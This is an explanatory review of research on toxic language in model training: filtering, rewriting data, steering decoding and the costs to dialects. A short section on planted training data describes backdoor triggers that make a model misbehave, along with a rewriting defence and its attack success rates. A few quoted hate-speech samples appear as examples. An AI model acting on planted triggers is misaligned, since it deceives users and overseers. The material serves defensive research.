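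E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

Here v<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are directions of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. If the directions for toxicity and medicine are 30 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.87, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.87 units away from medicine. At 80 degrees the overlap is only 0.17, and a developer can suppress toxicity with little damage to how the model handles medicine.

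In a tiny artificial model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, rare patterns were the most entangled with others. Adding more examples of the rare patterns reduced their entanglement to about the same level as the rest. By analogy, a language model trained on little abusive text may have entangled toxicity with another concept.

The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the numbers the model computes internally. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on C4 alone, and more of them were highly accurate. This shows that toxicity had become easier to find, but not that it overlapped less with other concepts, which the researchers measured only in the tiny model.

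The treatments produced larger differences. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data, using prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal numbers away from the toxicity direction as it generates text, and "preference training" means training it on pairs of better and worse answers.

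| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the other model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and helped less at larger shares.

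However, strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25, while the model trained on C4 alone rose only to about 18. It is fairer to compare treatments that leave the models with similar perplexity. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a perplexity of about 17 and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, far below the 19.8 of the strongly steered C4 model. But on RealToxicityPrompts it scored 14.3 against 13.3, so its advantage disappeared there. The case for training on 4chan data is stronger with weak steering, which hardly affected perplexity, and with preference training.

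Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to make them produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the other. They used only 200 prompts, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Whether larger models need the abuse

The models in this experiment were weak even by the standards of 2025. They scored 31% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where random guessing scores 25%. Adding 4chan data had little effect on those scores, but models this weak have few abilities to lose.

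A large model's training data might also contain plenty of abuse even after filtering. If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens and 0.1% of them are still toxic after filtering, that leaves 10 billion toxic tokens, about five times as many as in the training data of the Olmo-1B with 10% 4chan. The company might have reason to add more if forming a clear concept of toxicity depends on the share of toxic examples, as the tiny model suggests, but not if it depends on their number. The experiment can't settle this, and the researchers say developers should find the right amount by testing.

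Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a much larger model. Related studies give some support to both sides. *DATE-LM* (2025) trained three existing models on harmless examples, with or without a small proportion of unsafe ones. In the largest, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the unsafe examples raised the rate of unsafe answers on one test from 32% to 41%. This is a good reason to keep toxic examples out of a model's final training data, but it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose model also became more toxic until they treated it.

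*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered discussion of AI out of the pretraining data, in the hope of preventing models from imitating accounts of badly behaved AI. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training, and the paper concludes that the benefit is too small to justify large-scale filtering. These results may not hold for toxic language, which is a different subject and far more common.

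### Reading abuse without learning to write it

A developer might be able to train a model that both recognises abuse and avoids writing it. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict every token, including those in toxic text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, left toxic sentences in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The model still saw those sentences when it learned to predict the harmless text that followed.

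For example, a forum thread might contain the comment "You people are vermin", followed by a moderator's reply, "I've deleted that. Please argue without attacking anyone." The model isn't trained to produce the comment, but it is trained to predict the reply, which requires recognizing what was wrong with the comment.

The researchers tried this in the last stage of training OLMo 1B. A filter had already removed toxic documents or passages from its training collection, Dolma. They replaced about 5% of the final four billion tokens with Reddit discussions that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The resulting model recognised toxic comments better than one trained on the same discussions in the ordinary way, and wrote significantly less toxic text. These advantages remained after further training to follow instructions.

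Harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, which supports the view that a model has to be exposed to abuse to recognise it. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for predicting the most toxic sentences. That worked too, but the model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for the gentler method. The penalty apparently also made the model less likely to predict some of the ordinary language that appears around insults.

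The gentler method is promising because it discards nothing, but the researchers applied it only to the end of one small model's training. In a shorter experiment, adding more toxic text made the model's output somewhat more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. The method also relies on the classifier that detects toxic text. If the classifier marks harmless dialect as toxic, the model will learn to read the dialect but get no practice in writing it.

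### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. They filtered medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve a closely related subject, biology. With token filtering, an article about indoor farming that mentions salmonella once would lose the medical words but keep its account of how to save water.

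A classifier for single tokens needs context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, so the researchers trained theirs to use the words on both sides. They first tried keeping the medical tokens in the model's input without training the model to predict them, much like the method for toxic Reddit text. They also tried replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

In models trained on FineWeb-Edu, filtering became more effective as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with placeholders was as bad at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models did little better than guessing.

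To measure the effect on biology, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. When token filtering and document filtering reduced performance on medicine equally, the model trained with token filtering was better at predicting biology papers. In the largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. Document filtering did about as well on those questions but left more medical knowledge in place.

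Filtering tokens also made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused both at similar rates.

This seems to conflict with the finding that filtering out toxic text makes toxicity harder to recognise. The researchers think medicine is an easier case. A model trained without medical terms can refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar words, but "People like you should go back where you came from" contains only familiar ones. Their filtered models support this explanation, since they struggled to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease when both were unfamiliar. The figure of 1/7,000 therefore can't be applied to insults. Removing every token of that sentence would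 amount to removing a passage, and it would be absurd to remove any one of those tokens from the whole collection.

Token filtering is also sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower filtering threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge.

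Document filters have the same difficulty. In *DETER* (2026), which also filters medical text, the threshold with the best F1 score would have let through 15% of medical documents. Because models learn quickly from even a few such documents, *DETER* set a stricter threshold for the comparison and removed the highest-scoring documents until it had discarded 20% of the tokens.

### The effect on general ability

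Few developers would remove a fifth of the text if doing so made a model much less capable. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering need not have this effect. EleutherAI trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. The filter used a list of about 6,000 technical terms, and any document containing two or more of them was a candidate for removal. Filtering with the list alone removed about 10% of the training data.

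The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on most general tests, and sometimes better, except that MMLU scores dropped slightly when the developers used only the word list throughout training. When they had a classifier recheck the flagged documents during the final 50 billion tokens of training, and restored those it classified as harmless, the drop was minimal. Filtering more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. EleutherAI concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

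That conclusion is harder to accept for toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed 14% of C4 for toxicity, question-answering scores fell by 1.2%, a loss that was small but consistent as the filter became stricter. Their models were smaller and were evaluated on different tests, which may account for some of the difference. The subject probably matters too, because technical biology is a fairly narrow field, whereas toxic language appears in text on all kinds of subjects. A toxicity filter therefore also removes text on football, politics and medicine.

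General tests can also miss a severe loss that affects only a small group. African American English was so rare in C4 that losing all of it would hardly have changed an average score. A developer who checked only MMLU would not notice if the model gave worse answers to users who write sentences like "he running late."

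## Rewriting training data instead of discarding it

When a filter rejects a web page, it discards every fact on the page along with the abuse or bad writing. Strict quality filters remove up to 99% of a web crawl, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Recycling the Web*. They also cite a forecast that developers will use up the available text on the public internet between 2026 and 2032. Developers therefore have a practical reason to rewrite rejected pages.

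Some text isn't worth rewriting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters that remove child sexual abuse material and bioweapon instructions, since no developer benefits from training on either. Rewriting the rest has to work without human supervision, because nobody can check billions of rewritten pages.

### Using a toxic model to find toxic words

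Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, present a method called HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification), which rewrites toxic text in three steps.

First, an ordinary language model, called the base model, receives a prompt containing the text and an instruction to turn anything harmful into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". The prompt includes one example, in which "this is a terrible fact" becomes "this is a bad fact".

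The second step changes how likely the base model is to produce each token. A smaller model trained on hate speech runs alongside it. At each point in the text, both models score every possible next token, and a higher score makes the token more likely. If a token is much more likely under the toxic model than under the base model, it may be part of an insult, so HSPD lowers its score in the base model.

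The size of the reduction depends on how much the models disagree. HSPD measures the distance δ between their two sets of probabilities and converts it into a strength α between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

HSPD then selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the base model. A larger α makes it select more tokens, up to half the vocabulary. For each selected token, it subtracts α times the size of the toxic model's score from the base model's score.

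Suppose the base model has written "The council's staff are" and gives "idiots" a score of 8 and "slow" a score of 6. The toxic model gives "idiots" a score of 10, and δ is 1. Then α is about 0.41, and the score for "idiots" drops to 8 − 0.41 × 10 = 3.9. "Slow" keeps its 6, because the toxic model doesn't favour it. "Idiots" was about seven times as likely as "slow" before the change and is about one-eighth as likely after it.

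In the third step, HSPD produces 18 versions of each text, using six settings for how randomly the model picks words. The classifier Detoxify gives each version a toxicity score *t*, and an embedding model measures its similarity *s* to the original. HSPD keeps the version with the highest value of

λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives safety and similarity equal weight. A version with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.875, higher than the 0.81 for a more faithful version with toxicity 0.30 and similarity 0.92.

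### What HSPD achieved

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and used 640 of the rewritten texts to further train several existing models. They then gave each model prompts from ToxiGen and generated 25 continuations per prompt. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5 on Detoxify. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over all the prompts. Both measures depend only on the most toxic continuation of each prompt, so they run much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation.

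In the main result for GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, rewriting the training data gave a toxicity probability of 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier detoxification methods, including UniDetox. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.20, compared with 0.43 for the earlier methods. The untreated model was even more toxic.

| GPT2-XL | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
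|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.54 | 0.54 | 17.53 | 31.8% |
| UniDetox | 0.42 | 0.43 | 11.30 | 31.6% |
| HSPD | 0.18 | 0.20 | 21.45 | 30.8% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so the higher figure for HSPD suggests less fluent output. The output also became more repetitive, with the ratio of different words to total words falling from 0.26 to 0.16. But toxicity fell even for prompts about disability, from 0.40 to 0.19, although the researchers had left that subject out of the rewritten texts.

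HSPD also made larger models much less toxic, but its second step contributed less in these models. Training on texts rewritten with the prompt alone lowered OPT-6.7B's toxicity probability from 0.79 to 0.19, and the full method lowered it to 0.16. For Llama 2, an older method that compares two models reached 0.15, slightly better than HSPD's 0.16, and produced more fluent text.

These results may make HSPD look better than it is, because Detoxify both helped choose the rewrites and scored the models trained on them. This is the same problem as with Perspective.

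The evidence that HSPD preserves meaning is thin. In a simpler test with three versions per text, the average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.87, where 1 means that the embeddings point the same way. Choosing the best of three versions rather than generating only one had raised it by just 0.02. No people judged the rewrites, and some of the paper's own examples are poor:

- A claim that Jews are in charge, made with a slur, became "the Jews have taken control". The slur is gone, but the conspiracy theory is intact and may now get past a toxicity filter.
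- A misspelt, obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which is nearly the opposite.
- A wish to stab the members of a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly", which hides both the threat and the religion.

Hate speech also contains few facts worth saving. A better test would use texts like the complaint about the broken streetlight, which contain facts that a rewrite could remove.

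### Putting harmful text in a safer context

*Safety Pretraining* describes a method that changes the setting as well as the wording. Its researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They had Llama 3.1 rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 into 100 billion tokens of educational material, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They used pages that scored 4 or 5 to make dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons that read like web articles.

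To test these materials, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They then gave each model safety training, followed by harmless training in mathematics, which tends to undo safety training. Afterward, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
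| Safest pages and rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything, which fits the earlier evidence that models need some exposure to toxic text to recognise it. Adding the rewrites made the largest difference (10.2 percentage points), although the paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain. The lessons might have helped more if the researchers had added them first. Models trained with these materials did about as well on general tests as models trained on raw web text.

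General tests can miss what a rewrite leaves out. One of the original pages is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It mentions three Black victims and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The paper includes only the opening of this conversation, which omits the town, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. A model could learn from it that lynching was wrong, but not what happened in Duluth. The opening also describes the victims as hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

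### Historical documents

A developer who trains on historical text can't easily replace what a filter removes, because the supply is fixed. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) worked with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text mostly from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and newspapers. Much of it contains scanning errors. A detector trained on modern web text gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and scored words such as "army" and "fear" too highly. A word list would have done badly too, since "bitch" in one newspaper collection always meant a female dog or another animal.

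They therefore built their own detector, Celadon, by training a small classifier on labels from Llama 3.1. It scores each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of bias (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability). Celadon takes five minutes to label 100,000 passages, compared with nearly three and a half hours for Llama. However, people labelled only 15 passages to check Llama's accuracy, and *Common Corpus* (2025), the paper that describes the collection, cautions that Celadon may not work on web text without changes.

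The treatment depends on the sum of the five scores:

- With a total of 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage.
- With a total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else, Llama adds a content warning that explains the problem.
- Other passages stay as they are.

These rules are lenient. An article that scores 3 for racism and 3 for violence totals 6, so it keeps its original wording and gets a warning. This seems sensible for historical text, because a model can learn from the article what people once published, and from the warning what is wrong with it.

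Rewriting is riskier. The prompt asks Llama to stay as close as possible to the original style, tone and word choice, which should help preserve the period voice. But if a passage contains nothing except bigotry, Llama rewrites it to express the opposite view. An 1850s pamphlet defending slavery might become an 1850s pamphlet against it, and a model trained on many such rewrites could describe slavery as having had hardly any defenders. Arnett and colleagues do not report training a model on the rewrites, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

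### Recycling low-quality pages

Most pages that fail a quality filter are badly written or uninformative, not toxic. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether rewriting could make them useful. They started with web pages that had passed basic checks and used a classifier to select the best 10% as the ordinary training set. They then had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rewrite every page in the starting collection. They prompted the model to treat each page as a draft, work out its purpose, plan improvements and write a better version. They used a second classifier to select the best 10% of the rewrites, and mixed these with the original pages.

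About 82% of the rewritten documents the researchers added came from pages that the first classifier would have discarded. In the largest experiment, the rewrites doubled the training set from 34.5 billion to 69 billion tokens. But the researchers discarded nine tenths of the rewrites, so most pages still contributed nothing to the training set.

The table shows average scores on 22 tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

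| Model size | Best web pages | Best pages from a collection twice as large | Best web pages and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.9 | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 42.5 | 44.5 |

The rewrites raised scores by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points, more than starting with twice as many web pages did. The 3-billion-parameter model gained that much only with a mixture of 60% web pages and 40% rewrites, and it gained just 0.2 points with an untuned mixture. On MMLU, which the researchers scored separately, the largest model improved from 32.6% to 44.7%.

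Rewrites were a poor substitute for the originals. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on rewrites scored 31.7, compared with 36.2 for one trained only on web pages. Rewriting also took a lot of computing power. The researchers generated about 400 billion tokens, which they estimate would take 352,000 hours, or about 40 years, on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

### Invented facts

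Llama also rewrote pages that had no useful content. One was spam, a string of nonsense sentences with the search phrase "insert excel into onenote" scattered through them. Llama turned it into a tidy guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote. None of the instructions were on the page, so Llama was generating new text from its own training rather than recovering what was there.

Smaller additions are harder to spot. Llama removed stray advertising phrases in Serbian from a clumsily written article on surgery without blood transfusions, but it also added that such surgery lowers the risk of complications from transfusions. That may well be true, but the original doesn't mention it, so a reader who wanted to check the claim would find no source.

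The additions did no obvious harm overall. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewrites scored 26.6% on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 23.4% without them. It also did better on general-knowledge questions. But some of this improvement may come from facts that the much larger Llama model added rather than from the discarded pages.

A rewriting model can learn to stay closer to its source. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained small models to rewrite web pages, rewarding them for better writing and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rewrites kept 95% of the key points and omitted or contradicted the rest. A model that was prompted without this training omitted far more key points.

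Faithful rewrites also made better training data. A model with 400 million parameters scored 21.7 on a similar set of 22 tests with the rewards for faithfulness, compared with 19.5 without them. The small rewriting models were also up to 87 times faster than the method in *Recycling the Web*, so a developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to reduce costs.

### A more uniform style

Rewritten text tends to be shorter and less varied. In Nguyen and colleagues' selection, raw web pages averaged 1,451 tokens and rewrites averaged 719. The raw pages also contained a wider variety of word pairs, even in samples of equal length. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote pages as Wikipedia articles, and their average length fell from 1,243 tokens to 708. A limit of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite may account for part of that drop.

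Sameness in rewritten text can harm a model. In Yu and Xiong's tests, a model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 35.4 when trained on web pages alone, 34.0 when trained on a mixture of web pages and Wikipedia-style rewrites, and 36.7 when trained with their own rewrites. They also cite research in which models trained on the output of earlier models got worse with each generation. Other researchers attribute this decline to the loss of rare knowledge.

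Dialect is probably at risk for the same reason. Yu and Xiong measured meaning, structure and length, but not dialect, and their model's most common change was paraphrasing, which included correcting grammar. If it changed "he running late" to "he is running late", it would keep the key point but remove the African American English. Shao and colleagues list the loss of non-standard spellings as an expected result of detoxification. This loss would be harder to notice than the one caused by C4's word list, because the page would still be in the collection and an auditor who counted pages by author or topic would find none missing.

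Yu and Xiong also acknowledge that rewritten data may reflect the biases of the model that wrote it. GPT-5.6 Luna turned some posts against acknowledging climate change into posts in favour, and it would presumably do the same to training data. The bias could then spread to every model trained on the rewrites, and rewritten datasets can be large. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. A developer who keeps the original pages can at least compare them with the rewrites and redo the rewriting with a better model.

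### Planted training data

Rewriting can also protect a model from sabotage. An attacker may plant examples in training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. The phrase can look harmless, and later safety training may not remove the behaviour.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, rewrote every example before using it to train a model further, without first trying to find the planted ones. For each example, they retrieved the most similar safe texts from a trusted collection and gave them to the rewriting model as a guide. Across five kinds of attack on four models, attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence, 40.2% after rewriting without the safe texts and 30.7% after rewriting with them. In one timed test, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. In a separate test on ordinary training data, no model's average score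 on general tests fell.

This method treats every example, but nearly a third of the attacks still worked. In another test, Halloran and Bhatt planted harmful examples that worked without a special phrase. Llama 3.1 then obeyed 72.0% of harmful requests, up from 2.1%. Rewriting the data first held the share to 33.4%, still about 16 times the original rate.

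## Steering a model away from toxic output

No filter removes all abuse from training data, and users can put insults in their prompts, so a model may still write toxic text. Developers can adjust its word choices as it writes, train it further, or check its output before anyone reads it. Li and colleagues were willing to train on 4chan because some of these methods worked better on the resulting model.

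### How a model picks its next word

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can lead to an insult one time and not the next, so researchers usually test 25 continuations per prompt. A model that writes something toxic in 3% of its continuations will produce at least one toxic continuation in 53% of batches of 25.

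Steering changes the scores before the program picks a token. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this with two extra models. They trained an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that human raters had judged harmless, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that raters had judged toxic. At each step, all three models score the possible next tokens, and the method combines their scores:

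P = softmax(z + α(z<sup>+</sup> − z<sup>−</sup>))

Here z is the base model's score, z<sup>+</sup> the expert's and z<sup>−</sup> the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is a complete", there are three candidates for the next word, and α is 2, the value used in the main experiments. The scores are invented.

| | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
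|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 + 2(1 − 2) = 1 | 67% | 16% |
| stranger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2(2 − 2) = 2 | 24% | 42% |
| gentleman | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 + 2(1.5 − 1) = 2 | 9% | 42% |

"Stranger" keeps its score because the expert and anti-expert score it equally. Both were trained on the same kind of online comment, so the subtraction cancels most of what is typical of comments in general and leaves the difference in toxicity. But "gentleman", originally the least likely word, is now as likely as "stranger", and nothing in the formula preserves the speaker's opinion of the neighbour.

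Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, as measured by Perspective, fell from 52% to 13%. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32, roughly equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 25. The output stayed as varied as before. With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method did about as well as the best earlier one.

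### SASA

DExperts has to run three models at once. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that avoids this by using the model's own representations of text. The method, SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), first runs two million rated comments through the model and collects an embedding for each, then calculates the flat boundary that best separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones.

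MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) describes what happens when the model is about to write the twelfth token of a sentence. The model narrows its vocabulary to perhaps ten reasonable candidates. SASA adds each candidate in turn to the first eleven tokens and measures how far the result lies from the boundary. This distance, m, is positive on the harmless side and negative on the toxic side. The new probabilities are

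P = softmax(z + β · softmax(m))

where β sets the strength. Because SASA judges the whole phrase, the same word can gain probability in one sentence and lose it in another.

The table shows results for Llama 2 on prompts chosen because they reliably provoke abuse. "Worst toxicity" is the Perspective score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged across prompts. RAD is an older method that steers with a separate scoring model.

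| | Worst toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.87 | 5.3 |
| RAD | 0.48 | 7.3 |
| SASA | 0.43 | 7.2 |
| SASA and a list of banned words | 0.18 | 19.7 |

The banned words came from the same list that the makers of C4 used. Banning them made the output much less toxic but nearly tripled its perplexity, presumably because the model often had to replace an obvious word with an odd one. On harmless prompts, RAD's output was more fluent than SASA's. At the strongest setting, RAD had a perplexity of 6.4, compared with 7.6 for SASA, but 2.7% of prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 2.1% for SASA. SASA's clearer advantage is speed. A test that took 2.9 hours without steering took 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 with RAD.

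Steering can also change what a message is about. One prompt quotes a man whose message begins "Stupid slag you have no". Llama 2 continued the message with how much he hated her. With SASA, it continued that she had no idea what living with an eating disorder is like. The second version is less hateful, but it makes a different point and still contains the insult from the prompt.

### MAAD and the trade-off with fluency and variety

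*From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) deals with toxic prompts more directly. In its method, MAAD (Model-Agnostic Adaptive Detoxification), the base model writes a response as usual, and a small second model, the Detoxifier, corrects it.

A classifier finds the toxic parts of a prompt and a chatbot replaces them, for example changing "dumb little shit" to "silly little fool". The base model responds to both versions, and the Detoxifier is trained on these pairs to turn the response to the original prompt into the response to the cleaned one. It is first trained to copy responses unchanged, so that it doesn't edit text that was already acceptable.

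Removing everything that might be toxic tends to make a model's writing monotonous. MAAD counters this by letting the Detoxifier pick any word that is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely word. Few words qualify when the most likely word has a probability of 60%, since the others need at least 6%, but many qualify when it has a probability of 5% and the threshold falls to 0.5%.

Shang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 10,000 prompts. "Relevance" is the similarity between prompt and response, and "variety" is the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text. DeStein is another method that steers a model through its internal representations.

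| | Prompts with a toxic response | Relevance | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.4% | 0.52 | 33.8 | 0.87 |
| DExperts | 26.1% | 0.41 | 55.7 | 0.82 |
| DeStein | 11.8% | 0.43 | 49.9 | 0.87 |
| MAAD | 5.9% | 0.53 | 25.3 | 0.86 |
| MAAD without the word rule | 6.2% | 0.48 | 27.6 | 0.83 |

MAAD made the output far less toxic and kept it on the subject, with hardly any loss of variety. The word rule made little difference to toxicity but improved the other three measures. Perplexity fell below that of the untreated model, so the text was more predictable, though not necessarily better. Of the 5,000 most toxic prompts, 26% still led to a toxic response. When the researchers required cleaner training examples, the responses became less relevant.

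Other recent work also suggests that strong steering degrades a model's output, while moderate steering does little harm. *CausalDetox* (2026) reduced toxicity without affecting perplexity at moderate settings, but perplexity rose at aggressive ones. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that some steering methods noticeably reduced the variety of two models' output, while its own method kept variety close to the original level.

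### Preference training and output filters

Steering has to run every time the model generates text, whereas preference training changes the model itself. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the developer trains the model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one harmless and one toxic.

The change made by training can be shallow. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO and found that its parameters had barely changed. The parts that promote toxic words were still there, but many tiny changes elsewhere kept the model from using them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3.1, and found that reduced activity in "toxic neurons" explains only part of the drop in toxicity.

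In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues try to make deeper changes by training a model until its internal representations of toxic and harmless continuations look alike. On toxic test examples, a small GPT-2 trained this way had an average toxicity of 0.10, compared with 0.15 after DPO. But a model that represents toxic and harmless text so similarly might also be poor at recognising abuse.

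A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested a filter that had a model write up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a classifier rated one almost certainly harmless. If none passed, the filter returned the least toxic. This cut the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 5%. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 87% to 31%. The filter still returned toxic text when all four continuations were toxic.

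### The cost to dialects and minorities

Nearly all these methods learn what to avoid from labelled comments, and raters too often label African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether detoxified models inherit this mistake. They applied four treatments to GPT-2 Medium:

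- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model.
- An output filter picks the least toxic of ten continuations.

They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so the content was the same. A third set contained 1,000 harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". (They left out the output filter here, because it doesn't change the model's predictions.)

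Detoxification made the models worse at predicting this harmless text, more so when it was in African American English or mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As the researchers increased the strength of GeDi, this ratio rose to almost 400. That setting is too extreme for practical use, but the gap also grew as they strengthened the other methods.

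Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from treated and untreated models, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. All the treatments reduced toxicity. Most also made the writing worse, especially after prompts in African American English, where every treated model tended to change the subject. One such prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi's continuation began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, and crowdworkers who don't know African American English may have misjudged the continuations.

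Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. If a classifier has learned to treat dialect as a sign of abuse, steering a model away from abuse also steers it away from dialect, and stronger steering has a larger effect. This explanation fits what other studies have found about detectors, but Xu and colleagues did not test it directly by repeating the experiment with corrected labels.

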